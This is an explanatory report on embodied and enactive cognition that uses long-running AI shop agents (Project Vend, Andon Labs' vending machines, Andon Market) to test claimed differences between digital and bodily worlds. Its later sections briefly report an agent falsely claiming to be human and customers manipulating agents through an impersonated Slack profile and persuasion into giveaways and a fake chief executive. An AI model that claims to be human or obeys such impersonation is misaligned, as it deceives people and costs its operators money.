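# What long-running AI agents show about the differences between digital environments and the bodily world

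## Digital environments, bodies and long-running agents: the background

Embodied cognition is a family of views on which thinking depends on the thinker's body and surroundings as well as on the brain. Philosophers and cognitive scientists developed these views mainly to explain people and animals, but they also bear on artificial intelligence. If a mind needs a living body, in a world that it cannot restart and that can kill it, then a program that deals only in text and files may lack something that greater skill would not supply. For a long time people could argue this point only in the abstract, or about programs that played games and solved set problems. Since 2025, companies and researchers have let software agents run shops, hold real money and answer members of the public, in some cases for months. Those cases cannot settle whether machines think, but they can show which of the supposed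 differences between digital environments and the bodily world still hold when an agent works outside a test.

### Embodied and enactive cognition

This family of approaches is usually called 4E cognition, for embodied, embedded, extended and enactive. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the label came out of academic meetings in 2006 and 2007 and grouped approaches that had been emerging since the 1980s. Congdon, who tries to apply the scheme to AI agents on his website, explains the terms with everyday examples. Cognition is embodied in that the body shapes which concepts a mind can form. For example, a creature that walks sees a door as something to go through, while one that lives in water does not. Cognition is embedded in that surroundings make thinking easier, as an abacus does for arithmetic. On the extended view, some of those surroundings are part of the thinking,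 so a notebook can be part of a person's memory. On the enactive view, thinking arises in acting, and there is no clear line between working out what to do and doing it.

The extended view doesn't obviously exclude software, since a program can keep a notebook too. Most of the difficulty for software comes from enactivism, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes their original version, which emphasizes biological autonomy, from later versions that drop or dispute parts of it. The original version matters most here because it ties mind to life.

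The enactivist terms "sense-making" and "precariousness" recur throughout the subject. Thompson (2011), in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, describes living beings as bringing significance into the world through their dealings with it, and calls this sense-making. For example, sugar is food only in relation to organisms that need it, and that need makes swimming towards sugar the right thing for a bacterium to do. A system is precarious if it will cease to exist unless its own activity keeps it going. Unlike a stone, which lasts without doing anything, a bacterium falls apart if it stops repairing itself. Enactivists hold that things matter to an organism because it can perish.

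Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a system can judge its own success, and whether the standard of success is its own or somebody else's. (Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the method of training agents by reward.) They answer that large language models fail on both counts, because such models learn by imitating human text and rely on outside signals for evaluation. The first criticism fits a model in training better than an agent at work, which can read the error message when a command fails and try something else. The second is harder to answer, since someone other than the agent wrote down its goal.

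Whether a software agent could count as embodied depends on the definition of embodiment, which remains unsettled. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, observe that after decades of research it is still unclear what it means to say that cognition is embodied. On the loosest definition, anything that affects its surroundings and responds to them has a body of a sort, including a program that reads and writes files. The strictest definition covers only living organisms, which excludes even the best robots. Rather than debate the word, it is more useful to ask what a body in the physical world is supposed to provide that a digital environment leaves out.

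### The differences usually alleged

In this report, a disanalogy is a claimed difference between digital environments and the bodily world that someone thinks matters for having a mind. Six disanalogies come up repeatedly.

- People can reset a digital world. A chess program that loses starts the next game with all its pieces, whereas a cook who burns down the kitchen cannot go back to the morning.
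- A digital world waits for the agent's move. Nothing on the chessboard changes while the program computes. Weather, hunger and other people carry on regardless.
- A digital world keeps no past. Each task begins from the same starting state, and nothing the agent did in the last one makes the next one easier or harder.
- A digital world puts nothing at risk for the agent. Failure lowers a score and leaves the program exactly as it was.
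- People can copy a program, run the copies side by side and keep a spare. Nobody has a spare of a living animal, with its history, in a drawer.
- People can pause a program for a second or a year and start it again where it stopped. A person whose metabolism stops does not start again.

Complaints about resetting, waiting and the missing past concern the world the agent works in, while those about copying and pausing concern the agent itself. Risk involves both, because the world must be able to do harm and the agent must have something that can be harmed. Separating the world side of a case (customers, accounts, stock) from the agent side (the program and its stored notes) is useful because a difference between the digital and bodily cases may hold on only one side.

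### Brooks, Etzioni and the first software agents

AI researchers chose several of these features deliberately. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing considered building a machine with cameras, microphones, loudspeakers and a way to move around. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in a September 2025 blog post that Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine, but rejected it as too slow and impractical and proposed to see what a brain more or less without a body could do. Turing recommended games and codebreaking because they need little contact with the outside world. This isolation was convenient for researchers because their machines could not have coped without it.

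Brooks, then at MIT, thought the field had mistaken the convenience for a principle. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he complained that AI researchers gave a program one problem to solve and then another, but never a world "with continuity, surprises, or ongoing history". The program worked in a model supplied by its builders, where it perceived everything perfectly and every action worked. His complaint already included much of the modern list.

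Brooks built his alternative on two ideas, situatedness and embodiment. A situated agent deals with the here and now of the world, which directly affects its behaviour, rather than with an abstract description. An embodied agent has a body and gets immediate feedback from its own actions through its senses. Brooks gave two reasons for insisting on a body. First, a physical robot makes for an honest test, because its designer has to deal with noisy sensors and failed movements and can't just claim that they won't matter. Second, symbols inside a program refer to other symbols, and Brooks held that for them to have meaning, this chain has to end in physical contact with things outside the program.

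However, his own history of robotics includes machines that had bodies but hardly any of the other features. Shakey, a robot that the research institute SRI built in the late 1960s, moved through rooms that its engineers had prepared for it and where almost nothing changed while it worked. In some experiments a "gremlin" secretly moved a block, usually once in a run of many hours. The Cart, a robot at Stanford, faced no change except the movement of the sun, and the shifting shadows were enough to make it fail.

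Besides having bodies, Brooks's robots had to cope with an ordinary laboratory while visitors and cleaners walked through it, people rearranged the furniture and the lighting changed, and they had to act at roughly human speed. He treated these requirements as part of situatedness. One of his examples of a situated agent was Pengi, a program that Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote to play a video game. Pengi responded to whichever bee was chasing it at the moment and kept no record of a particular numbered bee. So even in 1991, the features Brooks valued in the world were not all exclusive to physical environments.

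In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni (1993), a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted the aim of studying complete agents in real environments but judged robots neither necessary nor sufficient for it. He argued that operating systems and databases were real environments too, and much cheaper to work in. He called his agents softbots, short for software robots. In *From AI Methodology to Internet Startup*, he later recalled that he started the project in response to Brooks's advocacy of robots as the only proper basis for AI research.

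A softbot acts by issuing commands and perceives by reading their output. In *Building Softbots for UNIX*, Etzioni, Lesh and Segal (1994) described one named Rodney, which worked in the UNIX operating system. Commands that move or compress files served as its limbs, and commands that list a directory's contents served as its senses. They argued that this environment was real, unlike a simulated room, and they could point to two features that no one had put there for the softbot's benefit. It was too large for any agent to know the name of every file on every machine it could reach. It also changed independently of the softbot, as users logged in and out and renamed or deleted files, so the softbot's beliefs went out of date.

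Etzioni and his co-workers faced a design problem with their softbot, Rodney, that wouldn't arise in a puzzle, because Rodney worked with files that belonged to somebody. Suppose a user wants Rodney to find the file called core-dump and then delete it. A planner that treats "there is a file called core-dump" as an ordinary goal can achieve it by renaming the user's paper to core-dump. Deleting the file then destroys the paper. To prevent this, they gave Rodney a separate kind of goal that it could meet only by looking, and a "hands-off" condition that forbade it to change certain things.

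They also wanted softbots to operate continuously, which would force designers to think about how a softbot survives, gets along with other agents and stays useful over time. They admitted that their softbots had achieved only a small part of what they were aiming for. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, gave a later version electronic mail, which let it contact other people.

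Etzioni's reply answers the worry about honest testing well, because an operating system in daily use is a real environment without the perfect perception of a model world, and a program that fails in it really has failed. The reply does much less to answer the worry about meaning, and it rests on a judgement that Brooks rejected outright. Etzioni regarded noisy sensors and the mechanics of movement as side issues that software lets researchers avoid. Brooks thought perception and movement made up most of intelligence, because evolution took far longer to perfect them than to add reasoning, and because he took reasoning to depend on them. Building softbots could not settle that disagreement. Etzioni's group also listed a softbot's ability to clone itself onto another machine among its attractions, whereas an enactivist would take that ability as evidence that the softbot has no life of its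 own to lose.

Brooks has not changed his mind in the decades since, and robots are popular again. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes how "embodied AI" is now used to mean AI built into robots and other physical systems, and agrees with Brooks that intelligence based on text alone may be incomplete. This usage requires a physical body by definition, so the question of a software agent's world hardly arises.

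### Embodiment and embedding

Philip Agre, who had co-written Pengi, and Ian Horswill offered a better vocabulary for the dispute in *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), which distinguishes an agent's embodiment from its embedding. Embodiment is the agent's life as a body, with finite resources, a limited point of view, a physical location and the ability to move. Embedding is its place in a structure, including its habitual paths, customary practices, connections to other agents, and position in a set of roles or a hierarchy. A shopkeeper is embodied in having two hands and getting tired, and embedded in having suppliers, regular customers and a landlord.

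A software agent can run a shop and deal with its suppliers and customers without having hands. Agre and Horswill do not discuss such a case, but their account allows for it because they count anything with consequences for a person's life as part of that person's environment, including distant events that reach the person by telephone. Only part of their list of what embodiment involves applies to software. A program has finite resources and can observe only part of its world, but it has no particular place in space that matters to it and does not move as an animal does.

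They call an environment a lifeworld when they describe it by the customary activities that go on in it. A kitchen is one lifeworld for a chef and another for a mechanic. They note that virtually all tools can be reset. A cook, for example, can wash a knife so that it is ready for any other job. Many other changes are irreversible, and a well-arranged lifeworld makes clear what has to happen before one of them. Their description therefore does not fit a simple contrast between a digital world that people can reset and a physical one that they cannot.

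They also point out that people often leave the record of their actions in the world instead of keeping it in memory. A cook, for example, can look to see whether the eggs are broken instead of remembering. A record of an agent's past can therefore exist outside its head or program and still guide what it does next.

### How a long-running agent works

The agents in the recent deployments have a language model where Rodney had a planner. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It produces only text, so it cannot open a bank account or check a shelf by itself. The agent acts through a harness, an ordinary program that calls the model, runs its tools, stores its notes and schedules its next run. A long-running agent is a language model that a harness runs in a loop on one task for days, weeks or longer.

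Suppose such an agent runs a small online shop, and a customer writes to ask for a refund on a broken mug. The harness detects the message and sends the model a text containing standing instructions about the shop, stored notes, the recent correspondence and the new message. The model outputs a request in an agreed format that names a tool and gives the details that tool needs, in this case to look up the customer's order. The harness runs the look-up, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

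The model's input now includes evidence that the order is genuine, and the model outputs a request for the payment tool. The harness may make the payment or hold the request until a person approves it. The people who approve, repair, pay for or stop what an agent does form its human backstop, and how much they do varies widely between deployments. Once the refund has gone through, the model writes a reply to the customer and makes no further request, so the harness stops calling it. The agent then does nothing until the next message arrives or a timer triggers the harness to check the stock at six.

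A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window, and a few days of messages and results will usually overflow it. The harness then drops the oldest material or has the model replace it with a summary. The model loses anything that isn't in the summary or in saved notes, even if a copy survives in a log. The agent therefore writes notes to a file or database as it works, for example that the mug supplier packs badly. A week later, the harness puts the relevant notes back into the text it sends, and the model acts on them whether or not they are correct.

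The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, usually do not change while it works, and Congdon counts this as a limit on how far the world can influence it. A month of the agent's activity thus consists of many short calls to the same model, connected by the harness and the notes. Several agents can use the same model at once and behave differently because their notes differ.

Congdon considers whether agents like this are extended, embedded, enactive or embodied. He thinks their cognition is clearly extended, since they use a to-do list much as a person would. He gives a lukewarm maybe on embedding, because one can still say where the model ends and the environment begins. He doubts that calling them enactive would prove much, since a thermostat also acts on its surroundings. He says they are not embodied, because they have no senses that form part of their thinking and receive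 everything as tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. His answer on embedding counts only the model as the agent. If the harness and the notes are also part of the agent, the boundary is harder to find, because the notes are both part of its memory and files in its environment.

Much of the machinery in long-running agents is old. Rodney already had a component that sent commands to the operating system, another that stored its beliefs, and a goal manager that started work at intervals or in response to outside events, such as a particular user logging on. Language models let agents handle a wider range of situations. Rodney's builders had to describe each UNIX command in a formal language, and had managed a little over forty, whereas a model can read a stranger's complaint about a mug and respond sensibly.

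The loop also lets us ask where each alleged difference comes from. Resets come from evaluation, where engineers usually give each agent a fresh copy of the same files or simulated shop so that scores are comparable. A shop with real customers can't be reset this way. The ability to copy an agent seems to have a different source, since its model, harness and notes are all stored data. Waiting is harder to trace. Between calls, the agent is idle while customers keep writing, which is almost the reverse of chess, where the board stays the same while the program computes.

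A disanalogy is contingent if a software agent could lack it and still be software, and intrinsic if it follows from what software is, so that no deployment could remove it. Which of the six disanalogies come from the environments where people have tested agents, and which come from software itself?

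## Stating a claimed difference so that a deployment can test it

The claim that people can reset a digital world is too vague to test with a real shop or bank account. It could mean that engineers usually reset the environments in which they test programs, which is true but only describes testing. It could also mean that someone can always undo whatever a program does, which is a claim about every possible software agent. A deployment could refute only the second claim.

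### What a single case can show

Digital agents supposedly have some features that living bodies lack, such as working in a world that people can reset. Such a feature is intrinsic if every possible software agent has it, and contingent if at least one possible agent lacks it. A difference can therefore be contingent even if every agent now running shows it and removing it would be expensive or foolish.

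If one software agent, even an unusual one, has ever worked without a feature, then the feature is not intrinsic to software agents. But examples of agents with the feature cannot prove that it is intrinsic, however many there are. Suppose a thousand agents all work in worlds that people can reset. Their engineers may have used the same few models and much the same harness, and kept backups for the same commercial reasons, so the thousand might amount to a handful of independent cases. Even a thousand independent cases would show only what people have built so far.

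Showing that a feature is intrinsic requires deriving it from what software is. Copying is the easiest example, because a machine that can read an agent's stored data can also write a second copy. This argument doesn't depend on how long the agent has worked or how skilled it is, so a longer or better deployment wouldn't refute it. It doesn't settle how much the copy gets, since duplicating the agent that runs a shop doesn't duplicate the shop's bank balance.

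People on both sides of the debate can mistake a pattern in known cases for a necessity. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesises that general intelligence requires a body, partly because the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have one, and partly because the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with our own. These are fair grounds for a hypothesis, but they don't show that a body is necessary, because evolution had only living bodies to work with. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, make this point against arguments that root intelligence in survival. Similarly, someone who finds that every software agent in a survey has backups cannot conclude that software agents must have them.

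A disanalogy combines two claims, that software lacks something and that a mind needs it, and a deployment can test only the first. Finding an agent whose mistakes nobody can undo removes one reason for denying it a mind, but the agent may still not have one.

It also matters whether a claim concerns software in general or only agents built on language models. Congdon, for example, complains that a model's weights stay fixed while it works. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a news recommender that shows a reader some articles, records which ones they click and whether they come back, and updates its policy for later recommendations. Its dealings with people change the program itself, so software doesn't have to have fixed weights. Congdon's complaint is still accurate for most agents that now run shops.

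### Four things to write down

Before looking at a case, an investigator needs to write down the claimed feature, whether it belongs to the world or the agent, what observation would count against it, and what could mislead them.

The claimed difference has to be strong enough to be worth refuting. An ordinary billing program that sends a thousand people the wrong bill has done something its owner can't undo, so in a weak sense software was acting in a world people can't reset long before language models existed. An enactivist could reasonably dismiss this example, because the replies didn't affect what the program did next. A better version of the claim is that no software agent has to keep working among the results of its own acts in a world that people can't reset.

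To assign a feature to the agent or the world, one must first decide what the agent is. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) separates a model in isolation, which cannot consult the world to settle a disagreement, from the larger systems that contain one and perhaps can. *Transforming Agency* (2024), an enactivist study of language models, finds it difficult to say what "the system" is even in ChatGPT, which involves input text, a network that transforms it, and hardware that works the same way whatever it is processing. For a deployment, the sensible choice is to count the model, harness and notes as the agent, because together they keep the task going from one week to the next. Everything else then belongs to the world.

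This division between agent and world is harder to maintain for an organism. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) treats being part of the environment as the basic condition of embodiment: events there can alter an agent's senses, its way of choosing and its means of acting. A fire that destroys a shopkeeper's stock can also burn the shopkeeper's hands. A customer who writes to a software agent can affect its notes but ordinarily can't change its harness or model. For software, then, the same question can easily have one answer for the world and another for the agent.

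The observation has to allow for degrees of irreversibility. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that a change is irreversible in proportion to the time and energy that undoing it would take, so smashing a glass jar is much harder to reverse than taking off its lid. They also count a state as terminal for an agent if the agent can't get out of it, even if someone else could restore some of the parts. An entry that reads "nobody can undo this" should therefore specify who would do the undoing and how much time and energy it would take. Software agents usually have a human operator who can step in, and the operator may need only five minutes to fix a state that the agent can't escape.

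Chen and Chen have already written criteria down in this way, and their results show how much the fourth entry, what could mislead, matters. They took three conditions from enactivist work on language: having a body that bears the consequences of action, taking part in exchanges that change both parties, and precariousness. They turned each into something a reader can look for in a published system. Personal agents that carry notes from one session to the next met only the condition about exchanges. Six simulated systems met all three. In one of these, DECIDE-SIM, four language-model agents lose power every turn, and an agent whose power reaches zero shuts down permanently.

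"Permanently" here means for the rest of the run, because an experimenter can restart the simulation. Chen and Chen reject a series of escape-room games for a related reason. An agent could die in one game, but the same roles reappeared in the next with their history intact. Under Chen and Chen's criteria, the possibility of rerunning the whole simulation doesn't count against DECIDE-SIM. That is defensible if the question is how the agent's situation is organised within its life, but ignoring reruns could mislead if the question is whether people can reset the agent's world.

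They also built an agent with a simulated body, which learned how different ways of speaking changed a partner's willingness to protect it. They compared runs in which damage to the body persisted with runs in which they reset the body. When damage persisted, the agent's choice of words affected the rest of its life. When they reset the body, the words still influenced the partner but no longer affected the agent's survival. This comparison changes one feature and keeps the others fixed, which a deployment rarely allows. Nobody can run the same month of a real shop twice, once with consequences and once without, so evidence from deployments is closer to observation than to experiment. It is good enough for finding a counterexample, but much weaker for working out what a feature does.

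### A wrong price

Suppose an agent runs the online mug shop from the earlier example. A café owner asks what forty mugs would cost. At £9 each the answer is £360, but the agent drops a zero and emails a price of £36. She accepts, pays, and cancels an order with another supplier. An hour later the shop's operator notices the mistake and restores the agent's notes and the shop's records from that morning's backup. The completed form for the claim about resetting looks like this.

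| | World side | Agent side |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed feature | People can return the agent's surroundings to an earlier state | People can return the agent to an earlier state |
| What would count against it | After the operator has restored everything she controls, the café owner still has the email and has acted on it | After the restoration, some change that the mistake made to the model, harness or notes remains |
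| What could mislead | The café owner is a colleague playing a part; the harness held the email back for approval; the operator treats a refund as a reset | The harness shows the agent the old emails, so it seems to remember the mistake |
| Result | The case refutes the claim, if the café owner is a real customer | The claim holds here, which doesn't show that it holds for all software |

The two columns differ because the operator controls the notes but not the café owner. After the restoration, the agent has no record of having quoted £36, so the café owner's acceptance is unexpected. Her emails may let the agent reconstruct what happened, but then it has to learn about its own past from records in the world, as anyone else would. A human shopkeeper may forget a mistake, but nobody can restore the shopkeeper to an earlier state.

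A refund would be compensation, a later act that makes up for an earlier one without restoring the earlier state. The café owner would have her £36 back but still no mugs. The form should record the details that determine how far she is from where she started. If she had replied at once to ask whether the shop meant £360, one more email would have settled it. The operator could not have made her unread the first message, but putting things right would have taken almost no effort, and an enactivist could reasonably regard the case as trivial.

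The agent's own account could also mislead. If it writes to the café owner that it is mortified and has been worrying about the order, that is not evidence that anything was at stake for it. De Santis and Rizzi (2025) coined the title of their paper, *Noosemia*, for users' tendency to attribute intentions and an inner life to generative AI because it is fluent and they can't see how it works. A case should therefore rest on what happened to accounts, messages and later behaviour, and the observation entry should leave out the agent's descriptions of its feelings.

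The same wrong price provides different evidence for the other disanalogies. For waiting, the evidence is when the café owner cancelled her other order while the agent sat idle. For the missing past, it is whether the agent handles her next enquiry differently without being prompted. For risk, it is who loses the £324, which here is the shop's owner.

### Whether a shop is still a digital environment

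A critic could accept all of this and still object to using shops. The original claim concerned digital environments, such as a chess program's board or a set of files. Once an agent sells real mugs to a café, its mistakes have lasting results because mugs break, deliveries go astray and café owners have rent to pay. On this view, the irreversibility comes from the bodily world, so the deployment can't test the claim about digital environments.

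This is the most serious objection to the method, and it is partly right. But most of what the wrong-price example shows doesn't depend on the mugs. Nobody had packed or posted anything when the operator found the mistake. The price and the acceptance were messages, and the payment was a change to two banks' records. All of these were digital, in the sense that computers stored them and sent them as data, but the shop couldn't withdraw any of them by restoring its own files. Likewise, a person who mistypes an account number and sends their savings to a stranger has only edited and submitted a form. Bank balances, contracts and messages are digital and have consequences, so a digital environment isn't necessarily harmless or reversible.

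The critic can answer that messages and balances matter only because of the people with bodies behind them. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes a legal version of this argument. Legal systems developed for embodied agents, and although the law also treats corporations as persons, a corporation consists of embodied people whose actions give it legal standing. On this account, a contract the mug agent makes is binding because there is an owner the café can pursue.

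Ma and Narayanan's own thought experiment partly supports the critic. They imagine an agent with no body that must earn a certain amount of money online in a fixed time. It sells code fixes, data processing and small software tools, tracks which pays best, and expands accordingly. A cooperative human helps by transferring money, verifying identity online and getting past websites' bot checks. Ma and Narayanan stipulate that this person only follows instructions, so all the ideas come from the agent. That protects their point about intelligence, but the agent still relies on a person to move money and confirm identity.

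The critic is right about where the consequences come from, but this doesn't support the original claim that an agent dealing only in data must lack a world that resists it and that people can't reset. If people at the other end of a connection are enough to supply such a world, then a software agent can have one without a body of its own. The critic could instead define a digital environment as one whose contents matter to nobody outside it. The objection would then succeed, because a shop is no evidence about such places, but the claim would cover only cases like chess programs and simulated shops. It would exclude even the UNIX system that Etzioni's softbot shared with other users.

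The objection is right that an investigator has to check which part of a deployment produced the result. If the only irreversible event was a delivery of broken mugs, the case is weak evidence about messages and payments, and the entry for what could mislead should record that. The objection is also right that a consequence for somebody is not necessarily a consequence for the agent. The café owner's body and the shop owner's rent explain why the wrong price matters to them, but they don't show that it matters to the software. Ma and Narayanan's thought experiment assumes in a footnote that computation and energy are so abundant that running the agent costs essentially nothing. That assumption is harmless for their purposes, but it removes one of the few ways an agent's continued operation could depend on its earnings.

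### What the parties expect

Ma and Narayanan deny that intelligence requires a body, so their argument doesn't depend on any of the six disanalogies being contingent. They define intelligence as having four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They argue that an agent can have each of these without being in physical space. They say three of the four require grounding, meaning that the agent's symbols have consistent connections to things outside them, but an internet full of people who respond can provide that. Prediction doesn't require grounding, they say, since language models predict text well from its statistics alone. On their view, survival is just a difficult, long-term goal, and a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could serve the same purpose.

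The argument depends heavily on the list of properties. Ma and Narayanan drew it from five established definitions of intelligence, and they acknowledge that different definitions could lead to different conclusions. They deliberately left out emotion, consciousness and the ability to create new goals, which they regard as human properties. On their account, a program that cares about nothing and does only what it is told could be intelligent. Enactivists could agree and still deny that such a program has a mind, so the two sides disagree less about software than they seem to. Ma and Narayanan still expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, and they allow that sensory experience in a body may be the only tractable way to get an intuition for physics. They regard the low bandwidth of digital environments as a practical constraint rather than a theoretical one, which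 makes it contingent in this report's terms.

De Santis and Rizzi go further and call the limits of digital cognition as a whole "not, in principle, ontological but technical". They see a simple form of enaction in agents that act on a digital environment, receive feedback, revise their plans and act again, in what they call a digital life-world. Their main reason for calling the limits technical is that engineers could build the same architectures into physical agents with sensors and motors. This shows at most that such agents need not lack a physical body. It leaves open whether an agent that stays digital can have what a body provides, and whether a robot that people can switch off and repair would have anything to lose. De Santis and Rizzi say that the claim deserves a much fuller discussion, and that they are relying on confidence that computing limits will fall and progress will continue.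 Their claim is best treated as a conjecture, which deployments might support by testing one claimed difference at a time.

Enactivists expect the main differences to remain in long-running agents. *Transforming Agency* concludes that language models fall short because they don't sustain themselves and have no norms of their own. It attributes these failures to how the systems are built and operated, so a longer or busier deployment wouldn't fix them. It grants that under a computational theory of mind, it is difficult to rule out that such systems are agents, and that whether they can at least operate "as if" they were agents is an empirical question. It also allows that memory, planning and tools make a model less purely reactive. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) restates the conclusion for newer products that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.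 It takes the conclusion from the earlier study, which Barandiaran co-wrote, so it isn't independent confirmation.

A deployment can test only some of the differences that enactivists claim. Cuffari and colleagues describe the human in these exchanges as the one "who alone has a stake, a body, a history, a becoming". A deployment could bear on history, because it could show whether an agent's past shapes what it does next, and on stakes, if an investigator can say what the agent would lose. It can't bear on autonomy when they call language models heteronomous by definition, meaning that the models' norms come from outside them, because no agent's behavior can be a counterexample to a definition, however long the agent runs. Anyone who calls that difference intrinsic still has to argue for it from what software is, and a critic has to answer that argument.

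## Choosing a deployment and checking which parts of it were real

The wrong price in the mug shop is evidence about resetting only if the café owner is a real customer. Published deployments need the same check. The companies that run these agents often keep part of the environment artificial, to save trouble or to protect people, and headlines about an AI running a shop rarely mention which part. An investigator has to find out who the customers were, whether the agent's emails reached anyone, and who had to approve payments.

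### What makes a case useful

A deployment has to last long enough for the agent's earlier actions to affect it. In a one-afternoon trial, an agent may never hear again from a customer it has dealt with, so the trial can't show whether the agent's past affects what it does next. Operators report calendar time, which is only a rough measure of how often an agent can face the consequences of its earlier actions, because an agent that sits idle for most of a week has fewer chances to do so than one that answers customers all day.

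The deployment should use real money, so that somebody loses something when the balance falls. In a simulated shop, the balance is only a score. It also helps if the customers are strangers. A colleague who knows about the experiment may forgive a broken promise, or may have talked the agent into making it as a joke. Strangers have no reason to play along, and the operator can't control what they do next.

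It matters whether the agent can act without approval. If a person approves every purchase, the worst ones never happen and the record contains only the mistakes that person let through. This makes the agent's world look more forgiving than it would be without the approver. People can also help by reminding the agent of its goal or repairing damage afterwards, so it is useful to know how often they stepped in, even if the agent needed no permission.

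Complete logs let outsiders check all of this. Most operators publish selected conversations instead, and the selection favours the funny ones.

None of the deployments described here does well on all six criteria, and the criteria conflict in practice. For example, an agent that can act on strangers without permission can also harm them, which gives its operator a good reason to end the trial early.

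### Project Vend: a real fridge and a pretend wholesaler

The best-known case began in 2025, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let one of them run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems by having them run businesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a web search tool, a way to keep notes, and the ability to change checkout prices. It talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It was told that it owned a vending machine, that it should generate profits, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

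The customers' side of this shop was mostly real. Anthropic's employees paid for actual drinks and snacks, and Andon Labs' staff came to the office to restock. The suppliers' side was simulated. Claudius's email tool for contacting wholesalers could not send real email, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. Nothing Claudius wrote to a supplier could reach anyone outside the experiment, so phase one can't show what happens when an agent misleads or offends a real supplier.

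The false information given to Claudius also affects how to interpret its mistakes. It was told it was using email when it was really using Slack, and Anthropic concedes that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive. When Claudius claimed for a day to be human, it already had some wrong information about its own situation. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked. Its steepest loss came from buying a batch of metal cubes, which had become popular with staff after a joke request, and selling them for less than they had cost. Anthropic published a chart of the shop's net value and a selection of incidents, but not the full logs.

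### Project Vend, phase two: promises without a payment button

A second Anthropic report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers the following months. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced the older model. Claudius gained a customer database, a record of what it had paid for each item, a proper web browser, and a tool for creating payment links, so it could collect money before placing an order. Two other agents joined the business, Seymour Cash as chief executive and Clothius as a designer of T-shirts and other merchandise. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London.

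Anthropic still gave Claudius no way to pay for anything, so that it would always check with a person before making a purchase. Claudius could quote prices, promise deliveries and collect money on its own, but its purchases were joint work with whoever approved them.

In the deployment described in the partner firm Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), human approval kept at least one of the agents' mistakes from taking effect. The report covers seven vending machines that the company had placed in the offices of AI firms and related businesses, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales. In one incident, people set up a Slack profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out because a person still had to complete the final step. In another incident, an agent sold $50 of store credit for $1, and a customer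 bought a thousand of these credits, which Andon Labs describes as a direct loss of $49,000. The agent had also offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It then reported to Andon Labs that it had promised goods worth about $493,000 against $40 of revenue, asked for guidance, and cancelled the orders. The agent did make these promises to customers, but most of the losses it calculated never happened.

The two companies describe the business result in different tones. Andon Labs wrote in August 2025 that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" by its team. In December, Anthropic reported that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, but that the business still couldn't reliably profit even from its most popular items. Observer, a news site, later summarized this as the business having become profitable. Anthropic also acknowledges that the agents needed a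 lot of human support, both to stack shelves and to get out of trouble with customers. When a staff member talked Claudius into announcing that an employee called Mihir was the company's actual chief executive, the people overseeing the project had to take the post back.

Nearly all of these customers worked for the company that had built the agent. The exceptions were journalists in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, where Anthropic set up a trial because it wanted a hostile environment that it didn't control. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports that they got the agent to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5.

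### Andon Market: a real lease and a protected staff

Andon Labs' next project put an AI agent in charge of a shop on a shopping street. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the company's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 in a bank account. They gave a debit card to an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to turn a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened on April 10, 2026. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hours, found painters and other contractors, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. To buy something, customers pick up a telephone in the shop and speak to Luna.

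Much more of this world is real than in Project Vend. The landlord, contractors and passers-by are acting as themselves, and Luna's emails reach real people. Luna also appears to spend money without asking for approval of each purchase. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) lists among Luna's errors an order of 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, 999 of which Luna put on sale. A person reviewing each order would probably have stopped that one.

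Andon Labs kept control of employment. It is the legal employer of the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Bloomberg, adds that if Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the worker's pay. In August 2026, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after Andon Labs had prompted it to look up its own attendance rules. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. This was the most serious decision taken at the shop so far, and it doesn't fit Petersson's description of his businesses, reported by Fortune (2026), as having no human "decision-makers".

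The Next Web goes further and claims that every important decision has followed a human prompt. That is too strong because, according to the same article, Luna chose the brand, the stock and the staff after a single general instruction. The claim does fit the dismissal, so the case is poor evidence that a software agent can fire someone on its own.

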